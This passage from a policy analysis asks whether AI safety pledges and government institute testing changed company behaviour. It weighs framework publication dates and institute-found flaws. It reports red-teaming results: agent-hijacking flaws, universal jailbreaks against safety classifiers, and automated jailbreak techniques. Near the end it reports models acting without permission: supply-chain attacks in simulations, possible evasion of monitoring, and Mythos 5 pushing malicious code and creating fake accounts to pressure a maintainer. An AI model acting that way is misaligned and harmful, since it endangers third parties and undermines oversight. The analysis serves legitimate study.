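Selection worked differently here than it seems to have with the AI pledges, which the companies with the strongest practices signed first. If dirtier companies join a programme, a simple comparison of pollution levels makes the programme look worse than it is. King and Lenox reduced this problem by comparing rates of improvement, but could not remove it, because a company that joins to protect its reputation might have improved even more slowly on its own. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, also discusses free riding, in which companies benefit from a collective effort without contributing to it. For example, non-members gain when the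 whole industry's reputation recovers.

The industry as a whole did become cleaner. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Someone who looked only at members would have seen falling pollution and might have credited Responsible Care. The industry replied that it had since replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a pledge with independent checks would work.

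The 33/50 programme had targets that were much easier to measure. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and total releases reached the 50% target a year early. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, so any cuts companies had made in the three years before the programme began counted towards its success. Two of the 17 chemicals also damaged the ozone layer, and the law was already phasing them out.

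Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to isolate the programme's effect on chemical companies between 1991 and 1993. They estimated how likely each company was to join, given its characteristics, and allowed for this when comparing releases. They concluded that participation had reduced releases of the target chemicals by about 28% relative to what they would otherwise have been. Participation also lowered companies' short-term returns on investment, as one would expect if they were making real changes rather than relabelling old ones.

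Khanna later reached a different conclusion with Martina Vidovic. *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007) examined a longer period and found that the decline continued a trend that had begun before the programme, with no reduction that could be attributed to participation. The disagreement is sobering because researchers studying 33/50 had numerical targets, hundreds of companies, and annual data on participants and non-participants from before and after the programme began, all of which researchers studying the White House commitments lack.

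### Starting odds for AI pledges

These cases can help set the prior odds that a signatory's conduct is due to its pledge. Von Stein's figures suggest an upper limit of roughly 1 to 2. Of every 100 states that eventually signed, 69 already had no restrictions when they signed. Even if all 100 complied afterwards, and signing caused every later change, it could explain the compliance of at most 31. The limit would be higher if some states had removed their restrictions in order to sign, but von Stein's conclusion implies that the true figure is much lower.

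Responsible Care suggests that the odds of a promise changing what companies do are close to zero when it has no targets or outside checks. The 33/50 programme had clear targets and public data, and the evidence on its effect ranges from substantial to none. The White House commitments are closer to Responsible Care, since they are mostly vague and nobody verifies them. If a practice matches one of these commitments, a reasonable starting probability that the commitment caused it, before checking the practice's date, is therefore between 10% and 20% (odds between 1 to 9 and 1 to 4). This is a judgement based on a few programmes in other fields. An investigator might start lower for a practice that helps to sell the product, and higher for one that only the White House had requested.

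The choice matters most when the evidence is weak. The table uses the likelihood ratios from the earlier example of the invented developer, which were 1.9 for the date of the framework and 30 for the internal memo.

| Starting odds | Starting probability | After learning that the practice followed the pledge | After also finding the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 17% | 86% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 32% | 93% |
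| 1 to 2 | 33% | 49% | 97% |

If they know only the date, all three investigators should still think the company would more likely than not have adopted the practice anyway, but once they see the memo, they should all believe that the pledge caused the company to adopt it.

A pledge can have a worthwhile effect overall even if it is unlikely to have caused any one practice. Wang and colleagues awarded 252 points, including 32 to companies that had no audio or image models to label. If the pledge caused one in ten of the remaining 220 practices, it produced 22 changes across the industry. The scores alone cannot show whether the pledge caused any of the practices, or which ones.

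## Did the summits lead companies to publish safety frameworks?

The pledge that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to test than the White House commitments because it specified a document and a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris, which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates to 10 February 2025. If the pledge caused companies to publish, signatories without a framework should have published one between Seoul and Paris, and companies that never signed should have been less likely to publish one. But the British government had already asked for something similar in 2023, and three companies had frameworks before the Seoul summit began.

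### What Britain asked for before Bletchley

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Six did so on 27 October, a few days before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also from the government, lists a seventh company, Inflection.

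The request covered nine areas, including security, testing and the labelling of AI-generated material. The first was "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembles a safety framework. Under it, a company would say in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will notify, and how dangerous a model's abilities must be before the company slows or pauses its work.

The request clearly led to some publications. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) explains that the company arranged its policies under the government's nine headings. A company writing for its own purposes would be unlikely to choose the same nine, so this is close to conclusive evidence that the request had an effect.

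However, most of what the companies published was not a safety framework. Microsoft described its existing governance, including a board it ran with OpenAI to review advanced models before release, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), a summary in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. Amazon described its model evaluations, risk assessments and security measures, according to AGORA's summary *AI Safety Summit* (2023). Neither company published a framework until February 2025.

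Britain's influence on the earliest frameworks is harder to judge. Anthropic published its policy in the same month as Donelan's request, and probably began work on it well before. The UK government acknowledged in October that several companies were already putting capability scaling into practice. OpenAI published its framework that December, and both the request and Anthropic's example may have influenced it.

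### What companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the pledge, which contains eight numbered commitments. The most important are to:

- assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
- explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds
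- refrain from developing or releasing a model at all if it cannot do so

Companies also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information.

The UK government announced that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks, and Ritchie and colleagues note that the pledge drew on them. For these three, the claim that the pledge led companies to publish fails a hoop test, because their frameworks came first. Google DeepMind is a less clear case, because it published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge, and may have hurried to have something to show at the summit.

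### When each signatory published

Sixteen companies signed in May 2024. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. The late signatories were Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the twelve companies that had frameworks by December 2025, all of which had signed.

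| First framework | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) | 3 |
| Between the summits, in 2024 | Naver, Magic | 2 |
| Near the deadline | Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Amazon (about 9 February), Microsoft (February), Cohere (February) | 5 |
| Draft near the deadline, final version later | xAI (February and August 2025) | 1 |
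| Unclear date in 2025 | Nvidia | 1 |
| None by December 2025 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI | 8 |

Some of these dates are more certain than others. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) gives the exact day for Meta, as does Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) for G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. The name of Amazon's file appears to contain the dates 7 and 9 February, which may be when staff finished the document rather than when they released it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives only the month, as does the name of Cohere's file, which METR (2025) links to.

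The Seoul pledge could not have caused three of the twelve frameworks, because companies published them before the summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes all twelve as published "following the AI Seoul Summit". The summit might have prompted Magic to write its framework, but signing the pledge probably didn't. Magic published the framework in 2024, and the British government did not list the company as a signatory until February 2025.

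### Could the cluster be a coincidence?

The Paris deadline fell 265 days after the Seoul pledge. If a company that published in this period was equally likely to do so on any day, the chance that it would choose the last ten days is 10 ÷ 265, or 3.8%. For several companies acting independently, the chance that at least k of n would publish in those ten days is:

probability = sum, for each j from k to n, of (ways to choose j companies from n) × 0.038ʲ × 0.962ⁿ⁻ʲ

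Of the five companies with the most reliable publication dates, Meta, G42 and Amazon published in the last ten days, while Naver and Magic published earlier. The probability of at least three doing so by chance is about 1 in 2,000. If Microsoft and Cohere also published by 10 February, the count is five of seven and the probability is about 1 in 660,000. The calculation leaves out xAI, which had only a draft, and Nvidia.

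The choice of ten days is somewhat arbitrary, and a narrow window makes coincidence look less likely. With the last 30 days instead, the two probabilities are about 1 in 80 and 1 in 3,100, so pure coincidence is still a poor explanation.

But the companies may not have acted independently, because Meta's competitors may have hurried to publish once Meta had. In the extreme case, one company chose when to publish and the other four imitated it, and the chance of that one decision falling in the last ten days is 3.8%, or 1 in 26. The companies had ways to influence one another. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and Amazon thanked METR for feedback on its framework.

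Even 1 in 26 would be a notable coincidence. However, the calculation tests only whether the dates were related to the summit, and a company that had long planned a framework might have timed its launch for the summit. Google DeepMind already had a framework when *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) appeared on 4 February, in the middle of the cluster. The company may have wanted to meet the pledge's detailed requirements, or to get attention while ministers and journalists were thinking about AI.

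### Copying, new laws and earlier plans

If companies were only copying competitors, we would expect the frameworks to have spread more gradually. Three companies had published frameworks by May 2024, but only Naver and Magic followed in the next eight months. Copying can explain why several companies then published at about the same time, but not why they waited until February 2025.

Preparation for a new law also does not explain the timing well. The European Union finished its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, and California enacted SB 53 that September, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Companies knew that European rules were coming and may have wanted to be ready, but this gave them no particular reason to publish in early February.

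Microsoft's two versions provide a better test. The February 2025 version covered three dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added sections on loss of control and harmful manipulation. These are the two of the European code's four risk categories that the first version had not named. This suggests that European law influenced the revision much more than the original.

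The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is that the companies already planned to publish frameworks. The closest thing to a public record of Microsoft's and Amazon's intentions is the answers they gave the British government in October 2023. The government had directly invited both companies to describe a policy on capability scaling, and neither published a framework for another 15 months. This is slight evidence against a long-standing plan, but either company might have begun planning a framework in early 2024.

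Among Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and G42, only Microsoft said that its framework originated in the Seoul commitments. It wrote that the framework "has its genesis in" them, and it kept that wording a year later. Meta (2025) described its framework as "in line with the commitment" it had made in Seoul, Amazon called its own consistent with the pledge, and G42 said that publishing reinforced its commitment. These three statements are about compliance, and a company could truthfully say the same of a document it had always meant to write.

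Microsoft's statement is useful but not decisive evidence. The company usually emphasises how long it has worked on responsible AI, and its president, Brad Smith, traced that work back to 2016 in the UK government's announcement of the pledge. By crediting the pledge, Microsoft takes less credit for its own earlier work. But in 2023 it also described itself as hard at work on the White House commitments, so it may routinely present its policies as responses to its latest pledge.

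### The companies that published nothing

Of the 16 original signatories, 13 had no framework when they signed. Seven of these later published one, counting xAI's draft, and six had not by December 2025. The pledge was therefore not enough to make a company publish, though it could have led some to publish that otherwise would not have.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the three members of the Frontier Model Forum that still needed a framework, all published one. Only four of the other ten companies without one did. A gap this large in the members' favour would occur by chance about one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that peer pressure helped. Those three companies also have large policy departments and more to lose from bad publicity. Some of the others may have felt that a pledge about the most advanced models hardly applied to them.

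None of the three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, published a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes separate commitments from December 2024, in which 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, promised to test models before release and throughout their use. None of those four appears on METR's list either. Signing the Seoul pledge therefore made no visible difference to whether Chinese companies published a framework.

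The one partial exception to the rule that only signatories published frameworks is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit. In July 2025 it released a framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, without having promised to. The framework has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, and it was intended as an example for other developers.

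The White House commitments provide another comparison group. Six of their 16 signatories never joined the Seoul pledge: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. None had a framework on METR's list. Seven signatories joined the Seoul pledge and had no framework in May 2024, and five later published one. If joining the Seoul pledge and publishing a framework were unrelated, a gap this large would occur about one time in 60.

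Selection probably explains much of that gap. A company that sells design software, for example, has little need for a policy on biological weapons. Apple is the most useful comparison because it trains its own general-purpose models, but it is only one company.

### Weighing the explanations

Bayes' rule can combine these clues for the five companies that published near the deadline. Four explanations are worth comparing:

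- **Pledge.** Without the pledge, the company would not have had a framework in February 2025 or for many months afterwards, even if it borrowed the text from a competitor.
- **Copying.** The company was following its competitors and would have done so without the pledge.
- **Law.** It was preparing for legislation.
- **Timed launch.** It had already planned a framework and chose the summit as the occasion.

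The table gives likelihood ratios for the pledge against each rival. The numbers in brackets are less favourable to the pledge.

| Clue | Against copying | Against law | Against timed launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five frameworks appeared near the deadline | 8 (3) | 8 (5) | 1 (1) |
| Companies linked their frameworks to the pledge | 2 (1.2) | 2 (1.2) | 2 (1.2) |
| No company outside the pledge had a framework on METR's list | 2 (1) | 2 (1) | 1.5 (1) |
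| **Combined** | **32 (3.6)** | **32 (6)** | **3 (1.2)** |

These numbers are judgements. If the pledge was the cause, the probability of a cluster near the deadline might be 0.8. If the cause was a single wave of copying that could have come at any time, the probability would be 1 in 26, giving a ratio of about 21. The table uses 8 because frameworks were becoming more common anyway, which made a wave more likely in early 2025 than in mid-2024. The cluster doesn't help distinguish the pledge from a launch timed for publicity, because a company seeking publicity would have chosen the same week.

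I gave the companies' statements a ratio of only 2 because most companies would have mentioned the pledge whatever their real motive. The last clue is evidence against copying and law as explanations, because both should also have influenced companies that never signed. Its less favourable ratio is 1, which assumes that selection explains the whole difference between signers and non-signers.

The record of earlier voluntary programmes suggested a starting probability of 10% to 20% that a pledge caused a matching practice. If the pledge explanation starts at 20%, the others might start at 30% for copying, 20% for law and 30% for a timed launch. If it starts at 10%, the others rise in proportion. The summits affected the timing if either the pledge or the timed-launch explanation is true, so the last column shows the sum of those two probabilities.

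| Starting probability for the pledge | Likelihood ratios | The pledge is why the framework existed | The summits affected its timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Main | 63% | 95% |
| 20% | Less favourable | 35% | 79% |
| 10% | Main | 43% | 92% |
| 10% | Less favourable | 20% | 74% |

The conclusion that the summits influenced when these companies published their frameworks is fairly secure. Even the least favourable calculation gives it a probability of about three in four.

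The claim that the frameworks would not have existed without the pledge is much less certain, with probabilities from 20% to 63%. The case is strongest for Microsoft. If its "genesis" statement warrants a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 2, the highest figure rises from 63% to 78%. The main obstacle in every version of the estimate is that companies may have timed the launch of frameworks they would have published anyway, which would leave almost the same public evidence.

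Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the companies it covers to publish safety frameworks. For those companies, the pledge could have brought publication forward by about eleven months at most, unless it also helped bring about the law.

### What the frameworks contain

Companies could respond to a pledge by publishing documents without adopting the safeguards its drafters wanted. METR compared the twelve frameworks and identified nine common elements, most of which correspond to something in the Seoul text.

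| Element | Frameworks that include it | In the Seoul text? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 | Yes |
| Oversight of how the company follows the policy | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | Partly |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Yes, though other kinds of threshold would do |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Yes |
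| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Partly |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | No |

The rarest element in the frameworks is a promise to use the best available techniques to find out what a model can do, since careless testing can lead developers to underestimate it. It is also the only element that the Seoul pledge doesn't mention. All three of the companies that had frameworks before Seoul now make this promise, and so do Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon. Those four cannot have taken it from the Seoul text, but they may have copied it from the earlier frameworks or learned it from METR or the Frontier Model Forum. This is good evidence that other developers and their advisers shaped the content of the frameworks, even if the pledge set the deadline.

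The core of the Seoul promise was to set thresholds and to stop both development and release if a company could not keep risks below them. METR compared the frameworks in force in December 2025, some of which companies had revised since the Paris summit, and found all three elements in only six. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote three of those. Of the 17 signatories that had no framework in May 2024, only Meta, G42 and Microsoft later published one with all three elements. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting release but not development.

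Critics disagreed about whether Meta had kept its promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported nine days after the deadline that most of the original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully kept it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended Meta for fulfilling its commitments, but objected that its framework covered only misuse. It also criticised thresholds that depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, arguing that nobody could be sure what "uniquely" meant. Mistral clearly failed, because it had published nothing. The verdict on Meta depends on whether the promise was to publish a framework or to satisfy every clause.

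Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI applied a much more demanding standard. They based 65 weighted criteria on practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risks. They then scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion.

Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Since at least one developer had already made each of those commitments, technical difficulty alone cannot explain the low scores. The gap was widest in governance, where the best practices together would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%.

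Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although the Seoul pledge called for thresholds at which risks become intolerable. Stelling and colleagues also criticised companies for using phrases such as "as appropriate" about important decisions. The AGORA copy of the Seoul text uses "as appropriate" several times too, so it left the signatories plenty of discretion even though they were promising to write firm rules.

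The scores are limited evidence of the pledge's effect. They measure whether a company makes a commitment on paper, not how good the commitment is or whether anyone follows it, and they depend on the assessors' judgement. No one estimated what each company would have written without the pledge. A score of 18% is poor by the standards of nuclear power, but it may still be an improvement for a company that previously had no framework. The pledge probably influenced the outline of the later frameworks, though there is little sign that it led companies to set precise limits.

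### Whether conduct changed

Amazon provides the clearest public sign that a framework affected what staff did. Its framework requires the company to test a new model before release and publish an account of the tests when the model comes out. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports an assessment of Nova Premier under that framework. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* describes further testing of the same model and mentions the Seoul pledge.

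This is evidence that Amazon changed its procedures, or at least how it organised and reported its tests. It is weaker evidence that Amazon did more testing, because the company had already described model evaluations and risk assessments to the British government in 2023. It also doesn't show that Amazon made any costly decision, such as delaying a model that had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025 did cost money, but they followed from a policy Anthropic first published eight months before the Seoul pledge.

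A company can also test its models without publishing anything. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, DeepSeek reportedly checked whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but kept the results private. The same paper cites a Concordia AI survey that found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. We therefore can't infer much about what engineers at Zhipu or MiniMax do from the lack of a published framework.

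Later assessments don't show that companies that signed the pledge were more careful than those that didn't. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek in July 2026. xAI had signed the pledge and published a framework, Mistral had signed but had not published one by the end of 2025, and DeepSeek had never signed. The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Stopping work on a dangerous model was the most demanding commitment that companies made in Seoul, and no signatory is publicly known to have done so because of the pledge.

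## Has testing by government institutes changed products?

Pledges usually describe conduct in general terms, which makes it hard to link one to a particular decision. Testing is easier to trace, because a safety institute can report a specific flaw and an investigator can check whether the company fixed it. The chain of steps is:

access → test → finding → report → fix → retest

If a company refuses access, the later steps never happen. If nobody retests, outsiders don't know whether the fix worked.

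### What the institutes found in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the British and American institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers two projects. In the first, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer to carry out tasks for its user. CAISI had early access, then attacked the released version and found two previously unknown flaws. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

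In the second project, AISI spent May to August 2025 attacking the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked them again. The two met about once a week. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden requests and answers.

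Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of its classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards forbid). The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many requests. Anthropic says this led it to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguard instead of patching the single flaw.

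| Step | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | AISI and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Both institutes and Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Prototypes, internal policies, models with some guardrails removed | Prototypes, design details, models with and without safeguards |
| Finding | Two flaws | More than a dozen reports | Several kinds of flaw, total not given |
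| Fix | Within one business day | Various changes, May to August | Patches and one restructuring, dates not given |
| Retest | None described | Repeated rounds | Tests of successive versions |

### Why a matching fix is strong evidence

One narrow claim is that CAISI's report caused OpenAI to fix the two flaws when it did. The alternative is that OpenAI was going to fix them anyway. If it would otherwise have done so on a random business day in the following year, which has about 250 of them, the chance of the fix coming within one business day of the report would be 0.4%. If the report was the cause, the chance of a fix that quick might be 40%, since companies often take longer. The likelihood ratio is then 100, or 20 decibels. If OpenAI had been due to fix the flaws within the next 20 business days anyway, the ratio would still be 8, or 9 decibels.

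The fact that the fix matched the reported flaws matters as much as its speed. Companies update their products constantly, so some update would have followed any report within days, but few would have repaired these two flaws. The evidence that the report prompted the fix is therefore close to a smoking gun. It depends on OpenAI's account of the timing, but a false account would have been risky because CAISI knew when it had reported the flaws.

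Anthropic's restructuring was a bigger change, but the evidence that the institutes' testing caused it is weaker. A new design can solve several problems at once, and Anthropic had other reasons to improve its classifiers, including the many reports it receives from public bug bounties. Dated design documents would show whether its engineers had proposed the change before the institutes found the jailbreak.

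### Who gains from the story

Both sides benefit from these accounts, which make the companies appear open and responsible and let the institutes show that they are useful. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, credits CAISI with "concrete security improvements" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same. These four sources therefore provide only two separate accounts.

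The institutes' endorsement still has some value, because they would probably have objected if a company had invented a finding. What the companies and institutes left out is a more serious concern. OpenAI describes what "some" of AISI's reports led to, but doesn't say whether every report led to a fix. Anthropic was still working on its response to at least one recent jailbreak. The share of findings that each company fixed, and how long the fixes took, would be more informative than a selection of successes.

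AISI claims a broader effect. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and had found dozens of flaws in work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Beaumont also listed improvement in safeguards among the trends in AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. We would expect that trend whether AISI's work had helped or the companies had improved their safeguards without it.

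OpenAI's biological safeguards show how hard it is to tell whether AISI's testing led to improvements. According to OpenAI, AISI believed that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the project, and that by the end, developing a universal jailbreak would have required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings. But OpenAI also put the safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which may have produced much of the improvement. Comparing them with safeguards that AISI tested less closely, such as those against fraud, would help. Faster improvement in the biological safeguards would suggest that AISI's testing helped, but it would not be decisive, because the companies had their own reasons to prioritise biological weapons.

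### Would somebody else have found the flaws?

Even if CAISI's report caused the fix, the flaws might have been fixed later without it. How much the report mattered depends on how long the flaws would otherwise have lasted. If other testers had a 50% chance of finding them each month, they would have taken two months on average, compared with 20 months if the chance was 5%.

Without CAISI, the flaws may well have gone unfound for a long time. OpenAI's own testers had not found them before release. CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker, and saw the danger only after combining expertise in conventional computer security with expertise in AI. A less specialised tester might have stopped looking. However, CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws, and bug hunters could have done the same.

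AISI's findings are harder to judge because OpenAI gave AISI's testers unusual advantages. The testers could switch off some protections and read the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI disabled the system that would normally have banned their accounts. Bug hunters without these advantages would probably have missed some of the flaws, but OpenAI points out that criminals would also have found them much harder to discover. The flaws that depended most on an institute's special access to find may therefore have been the least urgent to fix.

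Anthropic argues that public bug bounties and government experts complement each other, because bounties bring in many varied reports while the experts find subtler problems. This is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the two groups found the same flaw. A company's internal records could show such overlap. If AISI reported 12 flaws and the company's staff had already logged nine of them, AISI's testing would account for at most three discoveries.

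### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, AISI tested the launch version of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. SC Media reported that after about two days AISI had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step actions, but not to entire long tasks. AISI stressed that these were interim results from a compressed testing window, and the launch went ahead.

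On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic later said that a report from Amazon security researchers had prompted the government's concerns, according to Newsday. SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported a belief that AISI's work lay behind the order. The timing and subject fitted, because the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, had posted about the jailbreak three days before the order.

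Timing was strong evidence in the ChatGPT Agent case because the fix repaired the exact flaws CAISI had reported. The order against Fable 5 was a response to jailbreaking in general. At least two groups had found ways around its safeguards at about the same time, so the dates could not show whose findings had alarmed officials. AISI's result may still have added to the officials' concern.

The case also shows that private companies can find the kind of flaw that institutes look for. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said Anthropic had already completed testing with the government before release. If so, the government's testers had either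 missed the problem or thought it less serious. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic thought the problem minor and argued that less powerful models had the same weakness.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also flags more harmless requests. The company also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

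The Commerce Department partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5 on 26 June. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and found the safeguards appropriate. Fable 5 returned to general use a few days later. Every step from finding to retest took place, but Amazon made the finding and an export order created the pressure to act on it. The retest by CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, may have helped persuade the department to let the models return.

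### Did fixes spread to other developers?

OpenAI says its work with the institutes is "raising the bar for the wider industry". The best evidence for this would be a case where a second developer fixed the same kind of flaw after learning of it from an institute. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a case. Both companies mention universal jailbreaks, but this may be only because the same testers used similar methods on both.

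AISI could also spread lessons through partnerships and research. It announced partnerships with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026, and in February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers could use such research to test their own safeguards. If several of them strengthened the same weak point soon afterwards, and their engineers' notes cited AISI's research, that would be good evidence that the lessons had spread. Private warnings would be harder to trace, because an institute has reason not to say where its lessons came from. If it revealed one company's weaknesses to another, it could lose access to both.

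### Fixing a flaw and changing a release

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's work strengthens safeguards and helps companies "make risk‑aware deployment decisions". The accounts from September 2025 support the first claim. The second involves a harder choice for companies, because they can often fix a flaw without moving the launch date, whereas a delay loses sales and gives competitors time. To show that a finding delayed a release, an investigator would need evidence of the original date, proof that the finding arrived before that date, and a record of managers citing the finding when they changed it.

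OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful test case. OpenAI slowed its development in August 2026 because, after its own evaluations, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI also tested the model before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model tried to slip malicious code into other people's software more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. It ran such attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). All the attacks were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers designed to block them.

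OpenAI released the model anyway. In its own safety overview, it reported that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions, though it acknowledged that the model might evade some monitoring. Both results could be right, since AISI examined one kind of misconduct with a major safeguard turned off. OpenAI may have considered AISI's finding and decided that the classifiers were sufficient, or it may not have received the finding in time. To determine which happened, an investigator would need to know when AISI shared its results.

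AISI published those results on 28 September. The next day, news outlets reported that OpenAI had decided against launching the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which also had a tendency to act without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had failed the company's internal standards, according to *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues* (Kitson, 2026). AISI's published results seem unlikely to have prompted the decision, because they concerned the earlier model and a company would probably take more than a day to make such a decision.

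AISI might still have influenced the decision indirectly. If OpenAI had added a test for unsanctioned actions after hearing from AISI, and GPT-6.1 Astra had then failed it, AISI's work would have contributed to the decision even though the test was OpenAI's own. Checking for this influence would mean finding out where the test came from.

In June 2026, OpenAI said that it was starting the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. TechSpot (2026) traces the request to concerns at two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. A CAISI test might have informed those concerns, but OpenAI had also briefed the government on the model's capabilities. As with Fable 5, the public evidence shows that government pressure changed a release, but not that an institute's finding was the reason.

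Sometimes the clearest change is in how the institute runs its tests. In July 2026, models that AISI was testing took unsanctioned actions against real people. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that nobody was harmed and that it has since improved the security and monitoring of its tests. Anthropic carried out its own analysis of the model's behaviour, which is a documented response to the incident but not yet a change to the product.

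### When the institutes lose access

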